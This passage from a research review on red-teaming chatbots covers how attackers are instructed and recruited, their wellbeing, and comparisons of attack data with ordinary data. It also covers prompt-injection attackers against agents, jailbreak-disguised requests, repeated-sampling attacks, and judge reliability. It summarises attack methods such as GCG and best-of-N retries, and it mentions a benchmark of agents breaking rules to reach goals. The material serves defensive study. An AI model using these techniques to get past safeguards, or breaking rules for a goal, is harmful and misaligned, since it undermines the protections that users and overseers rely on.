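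The same main patterns appeared when an unnamed commercial model was used as the attacker and, separately, as the target. This makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one attacking model, but it doesn't show that people would respond the same way. The result for definitions seems especially unlikely to carry over to people, because a paid human attacker will not usually refuse the job after reading a definition of harm. The success rate also doesn't measure variety. People who see an example may copy it, which could raise their success rate while narrowing the range of weaknesses they find.

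Xu and colleagues' regression is better evidence about human attackers, although it covers only one change to the instructions. Both studies found that the wording of the instructions affects the attackers' success rate, and rewriting instructions costs almost nothing compared with hiring more attackers or running larger models.

### How researchers build attack datasets

Many researchers download datasets of attacks that someone else collected instead of instructing attackers themselves, so they also inherit that person's decisions about what counts as harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with such datasets, of whom twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones.

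One participant had judged chatbots' replies with the classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on their attack conversations, and so had adopted its definition of toxicity. What counted as a failure in that participant's research therefore still depended on the opinions of American crowdworkers in 2020. Participants seldom questioned the definitions they inherited, but one, for example, had removed 100 copyright requests from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with the labels.

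The datasets were also less varied than they looked. A participant who used a collection with more than 100 harmful actions found that most were rewordings of the same few. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single messages, which is a serious gap if the success rate of attacks rises during a conversation as steeply as Xu and colleagues found.

The interviews help explain why raters disagree. A reply may begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. It may explain how to do something dangerous, but the instructions are wrong and would not work. The same attack may succeed once and fail the next time. One participant could not decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he was working. All 22 participants came from computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields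 on attack testing.

Outside researchers also depend on the companies whose models they test. One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its safety experiments involved harmful content and broke the company's usage rules.

Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews reveal little about how large AI companies build their private datasets. They are more informative about public research, where one team's choices can affect many later studies.

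### How the work affects attackers

Attackers spend hours trying to make chatbots produce unpleasant material. Ganguli and colleagues reported that their attackers enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. Before the exercise, the researchers interviewed professionals who manage exposure to harmful content at technology companies. They also warned attackers about what they might see, told them to choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged them to take breaks.

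The reviewers had more protection, because they had to read conversations that other people had started. They could preview each conversation and choose to skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour no matter how many reviews they finished, and they shared a chat channel with one another and with the researchers.

The paper gives wellbeing scores only for these reviewers. Fifteen of them returned 49 surveys, rating ten feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive" and 0.92 for "inspired". Several reviewers added that the work was fun. The paper mentions surveys and informal feedback from the attackers but gives no figures for them.

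This is reasonable evidence that a small, well-supported group coped well, but weaker evidence about the 324 attackers, most of whom worked through an anonymous marketplace. The survey was optional, and anyone who found the work distressing could have left before answering it. Xu and colleagues found self-selection for skill, and there may also be self-selection for tolerance of distressing work.

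*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) contrasts Anthropic's positive results with interviews and press reports in which attackers described the work less favourably. Attackers know that they are talking to a machine and do not have to hurt anyone, but earlier research has found that people can become distressed after causing harm in a simulated environment.

The closest comparison is with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies and for whom there is much more evidence of psychological harm. Attackers also have to invent the worst cases themselves, rather than only react to what other people have written, which requires what *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls an "antagonistic imagination". When that paper appeared, there was little research on how this affects people, so the share of attackers who suffer lasting harm was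 unknown.

### Warnings and recruitment

A clear warning lets people decline work that might upset them, but it may make it harder to find enough attackers. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) explored this conflict in separate hour-long sessions with 15 people who design such tasks, 11 crowdworkers and 3 employees of crowdsourcing platforms. The tasks included labelling and moderating harmful content as well as attacking chatbots.

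Workers wanted specific warnings and some control over what they saw. One said the platform should stop showing sensitive content to workers who decline it. Another thought some exposure was almost unavoidable but wanted stricter enforcement for racist material, which had harmed them personally. Several preferred to decide task by task, because a general filter could also hide work they would be willing to do.

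The task designers worried about finding enough workers. One expected most workers to turn on a filter for sensitive content if they had one, leaving too few people for some studies. A platform employee suggested reserving tasks about self-harm for people with relevant professional experience. This would protect other workers but conflict with the designers' wish for a large and varied group of attackers.

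There is little established practice for settling these conflicts. The 23 task designers interviewed for *Locating Risk* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had no standard procedure or clear guidance for telling workers about risks. Some platforms provide basic tools. Prolific lets researchers mark a study as sensitive, and Mechanical Turk lets them restrict a task to adults who have agreed to see adult content.

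Both studies rely on small groups of volunteers, so they cannot show how often warnings deter people. They do suggest that protecting workers could affect the results of an exercise. In Ganguli and colleagues' sample, attacks involving child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common kinds, possibly in part because attackers were free to avoid subjects that upset them. Volunteers who choose their own topics may leave these subjects largely untested, so a developer who needs them covered may have to recruit and properly support specialists.

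Long exposure to harmful material could also distort the results. Some participants in Qian and colleagues' study had grown used to such material, and one task designer feared that numbed workers would stop noticing its effect on them. These workers might also stop marking milder replies as unsafe, although the study did not test this.

Automated attackers spare people from writing the attacks, but someone still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their simulated attackers' output. They warn that reviewing automated attacks exposes people to much the same material as carrying out attacks by hand.

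## Controlled comparisons of attack data with ordinary data

Retraining a model on attacks usually helps it against more attacks of the same kind. It is less clear whether retraining improves the model in general, or whether the money would be better spent on examples written without trying to beat a model. Dinan and colleagues' comparison with ordinary data suggested a trade-off, in which training on attack data worked better against attacks but worse on ordinary offensive messages. The most careful comparisons using human attackers come from language tasks unrelated to safety, where answers are easier to check.

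### A randomised comparison in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Everyone read short passages from Wikipedia, wrote five questions about each and highlighted the answers. One group tried to write questions that the language model BERT would get wrong, another tried to beat ELECTRA, a similar model, and the third had no model to beat. All workers earned $0.75 per passage, and attackers earned another $0.15 for each question that beat the model, so an attacker who always succeeded would double their pay. Random assignment prevented better workers from choosing one version of the task. But only the attackers had a financial reason to write hard questions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the model and the bonus.

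The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions. The researchers used these to build training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage in every set. One set held only questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. Another was a random sample of all the questions BERT's attackers had written for those passages, successful or not, and a third held ordinary questions.

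The table shows how RoBERTa performed after training on each set. RoBERTa is a stronger relative of BERT, and nobody attacked it in this study. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The attack tests come from an earlier project in which people tried to beat three different models. The last row is the average score on 12 other collections of questions.

| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on successful attacks | Trained on a random sample of attackers' questions |
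|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Attacks on BERT | 20.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Attacks on BiDAF, an older model | 40.0 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| Average of 12 other collections | 43.9 | 38.0 | 42.6 |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on successful attacks raised RoBERTa's scores by 6 to 10 points on other people's attacks but lowered them by about 6 points on average across 12 other collections. Ordinary questions gave better scores on all of those collections except DROP, a reading test whose writers had also been trying to beat a model. On DROP, training on successful attacks gave a score almost 10 points higher. BERT had smaller gains and larger losses than RoBERTa. Its scores rose by less than 2 points on two of the attack tests and fell by 5 points on the third. Ordinary questions gave it significantly better scores on nine of the 12 other collections,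 by more than 10 points on six of them.

With the random sample, RoBERTa kept its gain on attacks and lost only 1.3 points elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool the model may matter more than succeeding. Differences in the types of questions may explain why. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful attacks. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about dates seldom fooled it and attackers had little reason to keep asking them. A model trained only on successful attacks sees few of these easier questions, which is a reason for developers to keep failed attacks, as Vidgen and colleagues did.

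Developers also rarely train on attacks alone. When the researchers added the random sample to 23,100 existing questions, RoBERTa scored 7 to 9 points higher on attacks than it did with ordinary questions added. It scored only 0.7 points lower on average on other questions, so mixing the data removed most of the loss there. But ELECTRA's smaller advantage on attacks disappeared in the same kind of mixture, so the benefit depends on the model.

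### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The models in that experiment never changed, so attackers could keep using whatever worked. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether attack data becomes more valuable over many rounds, as the model improves and attackers have to find new ways to beat it.

Their task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. In the last round, for example, a worker wrote that the scientist Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. The paragraph supports this, but the model got it wrong. To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten paragraphs, taken from scientific, biographical, historical and narrative books. They collected sentences under three conditions:

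- **No model.** Workers wrote sentences without seeing any predictions.
- **A fixed model.** Workers tried to beat the same model in all 20 rounds.
- **An updated model.** Workers tried to beat a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the sentences collected so far under this condition.

Each condition produced 550 sentences a round, or 11,000 in total. Other crowdworkers checked the labels, and the researchers dropped sentences the checkers disagreed on, leaving about 7,000 per condition. The three collections ran in parallel at the same time of day, and nobody could work on more than one.

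For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same paragraphs, with no model to beat. They tried to make the sentences difficult in their language and logic, and removed 21 because too few crowdworkers agreed with the labels. People judged 93.2% of the remaining sentences correctly.

Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its gains then slowed and accuracy soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, a model trained on sentences from the updated-model condition reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. Accuracy with the fixed-model data was between the two, and the differences among all three were statistically significant.

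Attack examples cost about twice as much to collect and check as ordinary ones, so the budget for 20 rounds of ordinary data would cover about ten rounds of attacks. Wallace and colleagues still considered attacks better value, because additional ordinary examples helped so little after the early rounds.

The researchers attributed the result to more varied and complex sentences with fewer accidental cues. An accidental cue lets a model guess the answer without doing the task. For instance, if workers tend to word true and false sentences differently, a model may do well without reading the paragraph. To measure this, they trained a model on the sentences alone.

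| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of a sentence to its closest match (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy without reading the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Attacks on the fixed model contained about as few sentence-only cues as attacks on the updated one, but they were the most repetitive of the three sets by the similarity measure. Updating the model therefore seems to have increased variety, while the reduction in cues seems to have come from having a model to beat. Part of that reduction may only reflect the mix of answers. In the ordinary data, 58.5% of sentences did not follow from the paragraph, compared with 54.6% in the updated-model data, so a model that always answered "no" would do better on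 the ordinary data. The researchers also did not test the effects of variety and cues separately, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

The benefit was also narrow. Twenty rounds of attacks improved the model's handling of ten paragraphs, but on two established tests that used other texts, models trained on any of the three datasets did about as well as one another and the original model. The attack data also helped a newer model, ALBERT, on the same ten paragraphs, but by less. ALBERT reached 85.8% with data from the updated-model condition and 83.1% with ordinary data, or about 16% fewer errors with the attack data. None of the material concerned safety, where people disagree much more about the correct label.

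### When a more successful attacker gives worse training data

Automated attackers can collect thousands of attacks, so researchers can compare one attacker's data with another's. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PIPETTE* for attacks that plant hostile instructions in the material an AI agent reads. They ran two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, then trained agents on the successful attacks. Both programs learn by trial and error, with a reward for each success.

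Against agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39%. PISmith also collected more successful attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282. On Llama-8B, the two programs were nearly equal, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

The researchers then tested the retrained agents on 40 combinations from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that they had not used in training. Two of the three could adapt to the agent's behaviour. The table gives the attack success rate per combination for whichever of the three did best. The last column is for a new attacker that the researchers designed. In imitation training, the agent learns to copy the actions it would take without the hostile instructions.

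| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but with only 40 combinations, most of these differences are tiny. The gap between 25% and 27.5% is one combination, and the gap between 15% and 20% is two. Only the first row shows a large difference, 19 successful attacks compared with 11, and chance could account for some of that. The experiment is good evidence that doubling an attacker's success rate does not guarantee better training data, but weaker evidence that more successful attackers usually give worse data.

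He et al. think that both programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found a few strategies that worked and then reused them in different words. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and built a growing catalogue of strategies from the descriptions. A language model then graded how well the catalogue explained attacks from a separate collection, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The score should rise as long as an attacker keeps finding strategies that other attackers also use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell soon after the start.

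PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward when it succeeds in a way that the existing catalogue does not explain. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in every setting. However, it also had the highest success rate and collected the most attacks on both models. Greater variety may therefore not be the only reason its data worked better, and He and colleagues do not claim that it is. They have not checked the language model's grades against human judgements. They also ran only one pass of attack and repair, so they did not look for weaknesses that might appear only after retraining.

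### Why the results differ

Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on attack data did worse on most ordinary tests than models trained on ordinary data, while Wallace and colleagues found that such models eventually did better on one. The number of rounds partly explains the difference. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and ordinary data was also ahead early in Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment. But by the end of that experiment, attacks on a model that never changed had also overtaken ordinary data, so updating the model cannot be the whole explanation.

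The amount of data on each subject may matter just as much. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT training sets had about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had nearly 700 sentences per paragraph. A few unusual examples of a subject can leave out the basics, while hundreds can cover both the basics and the unusual cases. The 2019 experiment on offensive language trained its final classifier on 2,400 attacks, spread over everything people might find offensive, so in this respect it is much closer to Kaushik and colleagues' study.

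The results also depend on how the test differs from the training data. In question answering, attack data helped with attacks on other models but not with most ordinary questions. In the 20-round study, it helped with ordinary test sentences, but only those about paragraphs the model had already seen. Neither study found that attack data reliably improved performance on new material that people had written without trying to fool a model. PIPETTE adds that attacks on new tasks may still succeed if the training attacks repeat the same few strategies.

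### Tests on chatbot safety

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides direct evidence from chatbots about the distance between training and test data. It compared training on plain requests with training on disguised ones, which language models had written by applying jailbreak techniques collected from real users. The disguised requests are not attack data in the strict sense, because nobody wrote them to beat the model being trained. Each kind of data included harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, except in the last row of the table. The researchers added this data to a general training set for a model with 7 billion parameters. The first three columns of results show attack success rates per request.

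| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks that people wrote | Disguised requests like those in training | Harmless disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Both | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Disguised requests, harmful ones only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

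Each kind of data worked best on its own kind of request, much as in question answering. The mixture did nearly as well as the better of the two on plain requests and slightly better than either on disguised ones. Training on disguised requests also helped against human-written jailbreaks from a separate collection, but only when the harmless examples were included. Without them, these jailbreaks succeeded at least as often as after training on plain requests alone, and the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests. Testing only on harmful requests like those in training would have missed both problems, because the model's score on them was near perfect.

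Researchers have also tested variety on chatbots, but with automated attackers. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2b, a small Google chatbot, to refuse 1,024 attack prompts from each of six methods in turn. Training on their own method's prompts, which were both varied and effective, gave the best protection against the other methods that learn by trial and error. None of the other five sets protected the chatbot against those varied prompts. Using sets of equal size removes one of the uncertainties in the PIPETTE comparison. In the same paper, one attacker succeeded 98.45% of the time against Gemma-2b with almost identical prompts, but those prompts failed completely on nine of ten other chatbots.

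In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) automated Wallace and colleagues' updated-model condition. After each round they retrained the chatbot to refuse the attacks found so far, then started a fresh attacker. For comparison, they gave another attacker the same number of tries against a chatbot that never changed. About 31% of the updated-condition attacks got past a chatbot trained on the fixed-condition attacks, while only 0.07% of the fixed-condition attacks got past a chatbot trained on the updated-condition ones. The variety of attacks stopped increasing after about five rounds. The advantage also extended to nine other chatbots, which resisted between 97.5% and 99.4% of test attacks after training on the updated-condition attacks, compared with between 56.2% and 99.7% after training on the fixed-condition attacks. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage,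 because the test included attacks from the attackers being compared.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to both attack and defend, so both sides were updated continuously. The attacker could win by provoking a refusal of a harmless request, so the defender could not succeed by refusing everything. The model's attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Across 14 safety benchmarks, models trained this way were also more robust than models trained on stored attacks.

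These experiments support updating the target chatbot and seeking varied attacks, at least when the attackers are programs and an automatic classifier decides what counts as harmful. It is an extrapolation from Wallace and colleagues' ten paragraphs to expect that people would respond to an updated chatbot in the same way, or that human attack data will overtake ordinary data after enough rounds. A direct test would need crowdworkers to attack a chatbot over many rounds and a comparison group to write the same number of safety examples without attacking one.

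## What a count of failed attacks can show

Suppose that crowdworkers attack a chatbot 180 times and every attack fails. To conclude that the chatbot is robust, a developer has to accept four premises:

1. Future attackers will use much the same attacks as the testers.
2. The judges correctly recognised which attacks had worked.
3. The testers tried as hard as future attackers will.
4. The chatbot in use is the one that people tested.

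Even when all four are true, 180 attacks are only a sample, and a weak system can get through a small test by luck.

### The effect of chance

If each attack independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 180 attacks and a *p* of 1.7%, that is just under 5%. If *p* were higher, all 180 attacks would fail even less often, so when they do all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 1.7%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* attacks with no successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

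Medical researchers also use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule accounts for the number of patients but not for how thoroughly the researchers looked, and it has the same gap when applied to chatbots.

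Most tests find some failures. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook's chatbot, the system with the best safety classifier gave acceptable replies to 170 of 180 stored attacks, or 94.4%. A standard way to put a range on such a figure is the Wilson interval, where *q* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of 90.1% to 97.0%, so the true failure rate on attacks like these could plausibly be from 3% to almost 10%. An earlier classifier scored 157 out of 180. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 13 percentage points. The newer classifier was probably better, but the test does not show by how much.

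The more familiar textbook interval, based on the central limit theorem, is *q* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for small tests. When a system never fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true scores. In tests of 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

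All these formulas need independent trials, or an adjustment for groups of similar ones. Crowdworkers often reuse an idea, so their attacks tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 180 attacks might be 30 ideas, each worded six ways with the same result. The test would then have only 30 independent trials, and even if no attack succeeded, the chatbot's failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

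### Users who keep trying

A small chance that an attack succeeds matters much more when the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At 1.7% per attempt, the upper limit after 180 trials without a successful attack, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 40 attempts.

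Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared single and repeated attempts on Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They sent it 50 harmful requests without disguising them, and none succeeded on a single try. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. They then collected 100 replies to each request at an ordinary randomness setting. A judge model scored how specific and convincing the replies were, and by its scores half of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. An informal check by one of the researchers put the share at about 42%. If all the requests were equally risky, a failure rate of 0.7% per reply would produce the judge's result, and trying each of the 50 requests once would usually reveal no failures at that rate.

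Some requests are riskier than others, which affects what repetition can achieve. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the rest never do, for an average of 0.1%. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts, choosing a new request at random each time, has a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who chooses one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 5% chance, because the other 95% of requests never work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the two cases separately for this reason. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a related pattern in real models. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over many prompts usually shrinks more slowly, following a power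 law. A user who wants one particular harmful answer may therefore find it harder to succeed than one who will accept any harmful answer.

At Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences between prompts to predict failures that a small test had not yet found. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability *p* of a particular harmful output, even if it had never occurred. The chance of at least one harmful output over *n* prompts is then:

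1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A few risky prompts can account for most of the risk. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities, converted each to −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line to these values against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They extended the line to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but they are more useful to a developer than a count of zero failures.

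Attackers can also put more effort into each attempt. Feffer and colleagues used language models as simulated attackers, which had no success until an automated method refined their prompts. An exercise that stopped at the first versions of the prompts would have made all five target models look robust. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start of simulated conversations to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn.

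### Attacks that the test left out

The statistical limits apply only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test, meaning the same methods, subjects and wording in the same proportions. If testers use only direct requests and none succeeds, they can put an upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate for direct requests, but not for disguised ones, even if they try 3,000 direct requests.

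A determined user drops attacks that fail, varies those that come close and borrows new ones from other people, rather than choosing at random from the testers' collection. One weakness is enough for that user to succeed, even if it is very rare in the test or missing from it. For example, nobody could have predicted from a count of failed text-only attacks how easily emoji would fool a hate-speech classifier after four rounds of repair.

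Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limit. The researchers deliberately used attackers who did not adapt, and they warn that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Developers can instead search for the worst failures, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find problems too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions given to testers also limit which harms an exercise can find.

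### What the judge counts as harmful

A clean record may also mean that the judge missed successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels and found that judges that did well in ordinary validation did not always do well on attacks. Attacks can distort a model's wording, and a judge that works well on one model's replies may do worse on another's.

People also disagree about what "harmful" means, and many researchers never define it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attack testing. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

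Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They used an automated attack called GCG on two small Llama models, with 520 harmful requests for each, and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges. One judge searched for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four used GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every reply. The table shows the attack success rate per request for the human labels and for the two judges whose results differed most on which model was safer.

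| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The other six judges put the two models within a percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it passed 14 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, that the annotator considered harmful. OpenAI's classifier made Llama 3 look more dangerous, mainly because it flagged 32 refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Only the difference under OpenAI's classifier remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

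Across both models, OpenAI's classifier flagged 58 replies as harmful, an attack success rate of 5.6%. The annotator labelled 48 harmful, a rate of 4.6%. Only 13 replies were in both groups, so a judge can give a roughly correct success rate even when most of the replies it flags are the wrong ones.

Some of the disagreements were over what counts as harmful, rather than mistakes. In one case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as a parody. The annotator counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another annotator could reasonably use a different rule. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one version of GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or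 more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

The rule of three gives too low an upper limit when the judge misses failures. The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 replies that the annotator marked harmful, or 56%. If a judge with the same detection rate found no failures in 180 attacks, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 3% (1.7% ÷ 0.56) instead of 1.7%.

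Very crude judges can be wrong by much more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks translated into less widely used languages. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that scored the content of the replies gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

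Wan and colleagues' results come from one annotator and two older models, but they suggest that the choice of judge matters most when differences are small. The researchers also tried a stronger attack, which changes the model internally so that it stops refusing. All eight judges scored it 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG. A difference that large is clear whichever judge a researcher picks, but the difference between two fairly robust chatbots may not be.

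### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To check conceptual coherence, researchers need to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what resources and information the attackers can use. Without these details, a comparison may be like judging two drugs by one's two-year survival rate and the other's three-year rate.

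One experiment tested how much the number of tries matters by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. With one reply per request, the success rate was about 20% under nearly every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 replies.

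Unequal numbers of tries undermine some claims about sophisticated attacks. In a published comparison, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests to a Llama 2 model with about 50 tries at each, while the plain requests had only one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries each at a highly random setting, 83% succeeded. The judges were not identical, so the remaining gap means little. Nguyen and colleagues found that a similar change could reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that uses a fictional scenario. After they changed the number and arrangement of tries, with at most five per attack, the rewriting attack's rate was 16% and the fictional scenario's was 66%.

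The requests can also be a poor measure of harm. In the same published comparison, answering any of ten requests about political activities was supposed to break OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The score still counts answers to those last two as successful attacks.

To compare a chatbot before and after a repair, a developer therefore needs equally capable attackers with the same goals and number of tries, and a judge that is equally accurate on both versions. The judge's accuracy is easy to overlook, but it can change if the repair alters how the chatbot refuses. Two automated judges often mistook the distinctive safe replies of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for harmful ones. If a repair introduced a similar style, a real improvement could look smaller than it was, or even like a decline.

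### When the chatbot changes

A test result also applies only to the version of the chatbot that was tested. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker used matched attacks on three Anthropic models. Fable 5 resisted them much better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, lost most of that improvement. The weak points also shifted between subjects, so an overall score could have hidden new problems.

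*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which tested whether AI agents broke rules in pursuit of a goal, not whether they resisted attackers. The newer model did better in five families and worse in four, so newer versions are not reliably safer, although some of the differences may be due to chance.

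People outside the company may not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a list of questions about what companies disclose, including which version runs in the chatbot, whether the safety report names the exact version tested, and whether the company repeats the tests after an update. Without these answers, a user cannot tell whether a published result still applies.

### What theory predicts about further rounds

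In a build-break-fix cycle, developers change the system on purpose, so every repair makes the previous count out of date. They hope that each version will be better than the last. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether repeated rounds guarantee this. Each round in their mathematical model has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier that gets at most a small fraction ε of the training data wrong.
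2. Attackers find all the mistakes that the classifier makes on the messages of interest.
3. Developers add these mistakes to the training data, giving equal weight to the original data and to each round's mistakes.

After the last round, the classifiers from all rounds vote on each message. The basic model assumes that every message has a correct label and that a perfect classifier exists.

If ε is zero, three rounds are enough to eliminate all mistakes. Each new classifier correctly classifies every message the earlier ones got wrong, so no two classifiers are wrong about the same message, and the majority vote of the three is always correct.

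With a small ε, three rounds still help a lot. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data matches the messages of interest. The first classifier gets 1% of messages wrong. These mistakes make up half of the next round's training data, so the second classifier can repeat at most 2% of them, or 0.02% of all messages. It may get up to 2% of all messages wrong. In the third round, each part of the data has a weight of one-third, so the third classifier can repeat at most 3% of the first classifier's mistakes (0.03% of all messages) and 3% of the second's (0.06%). The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens for at most 0.11% of messages. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε².

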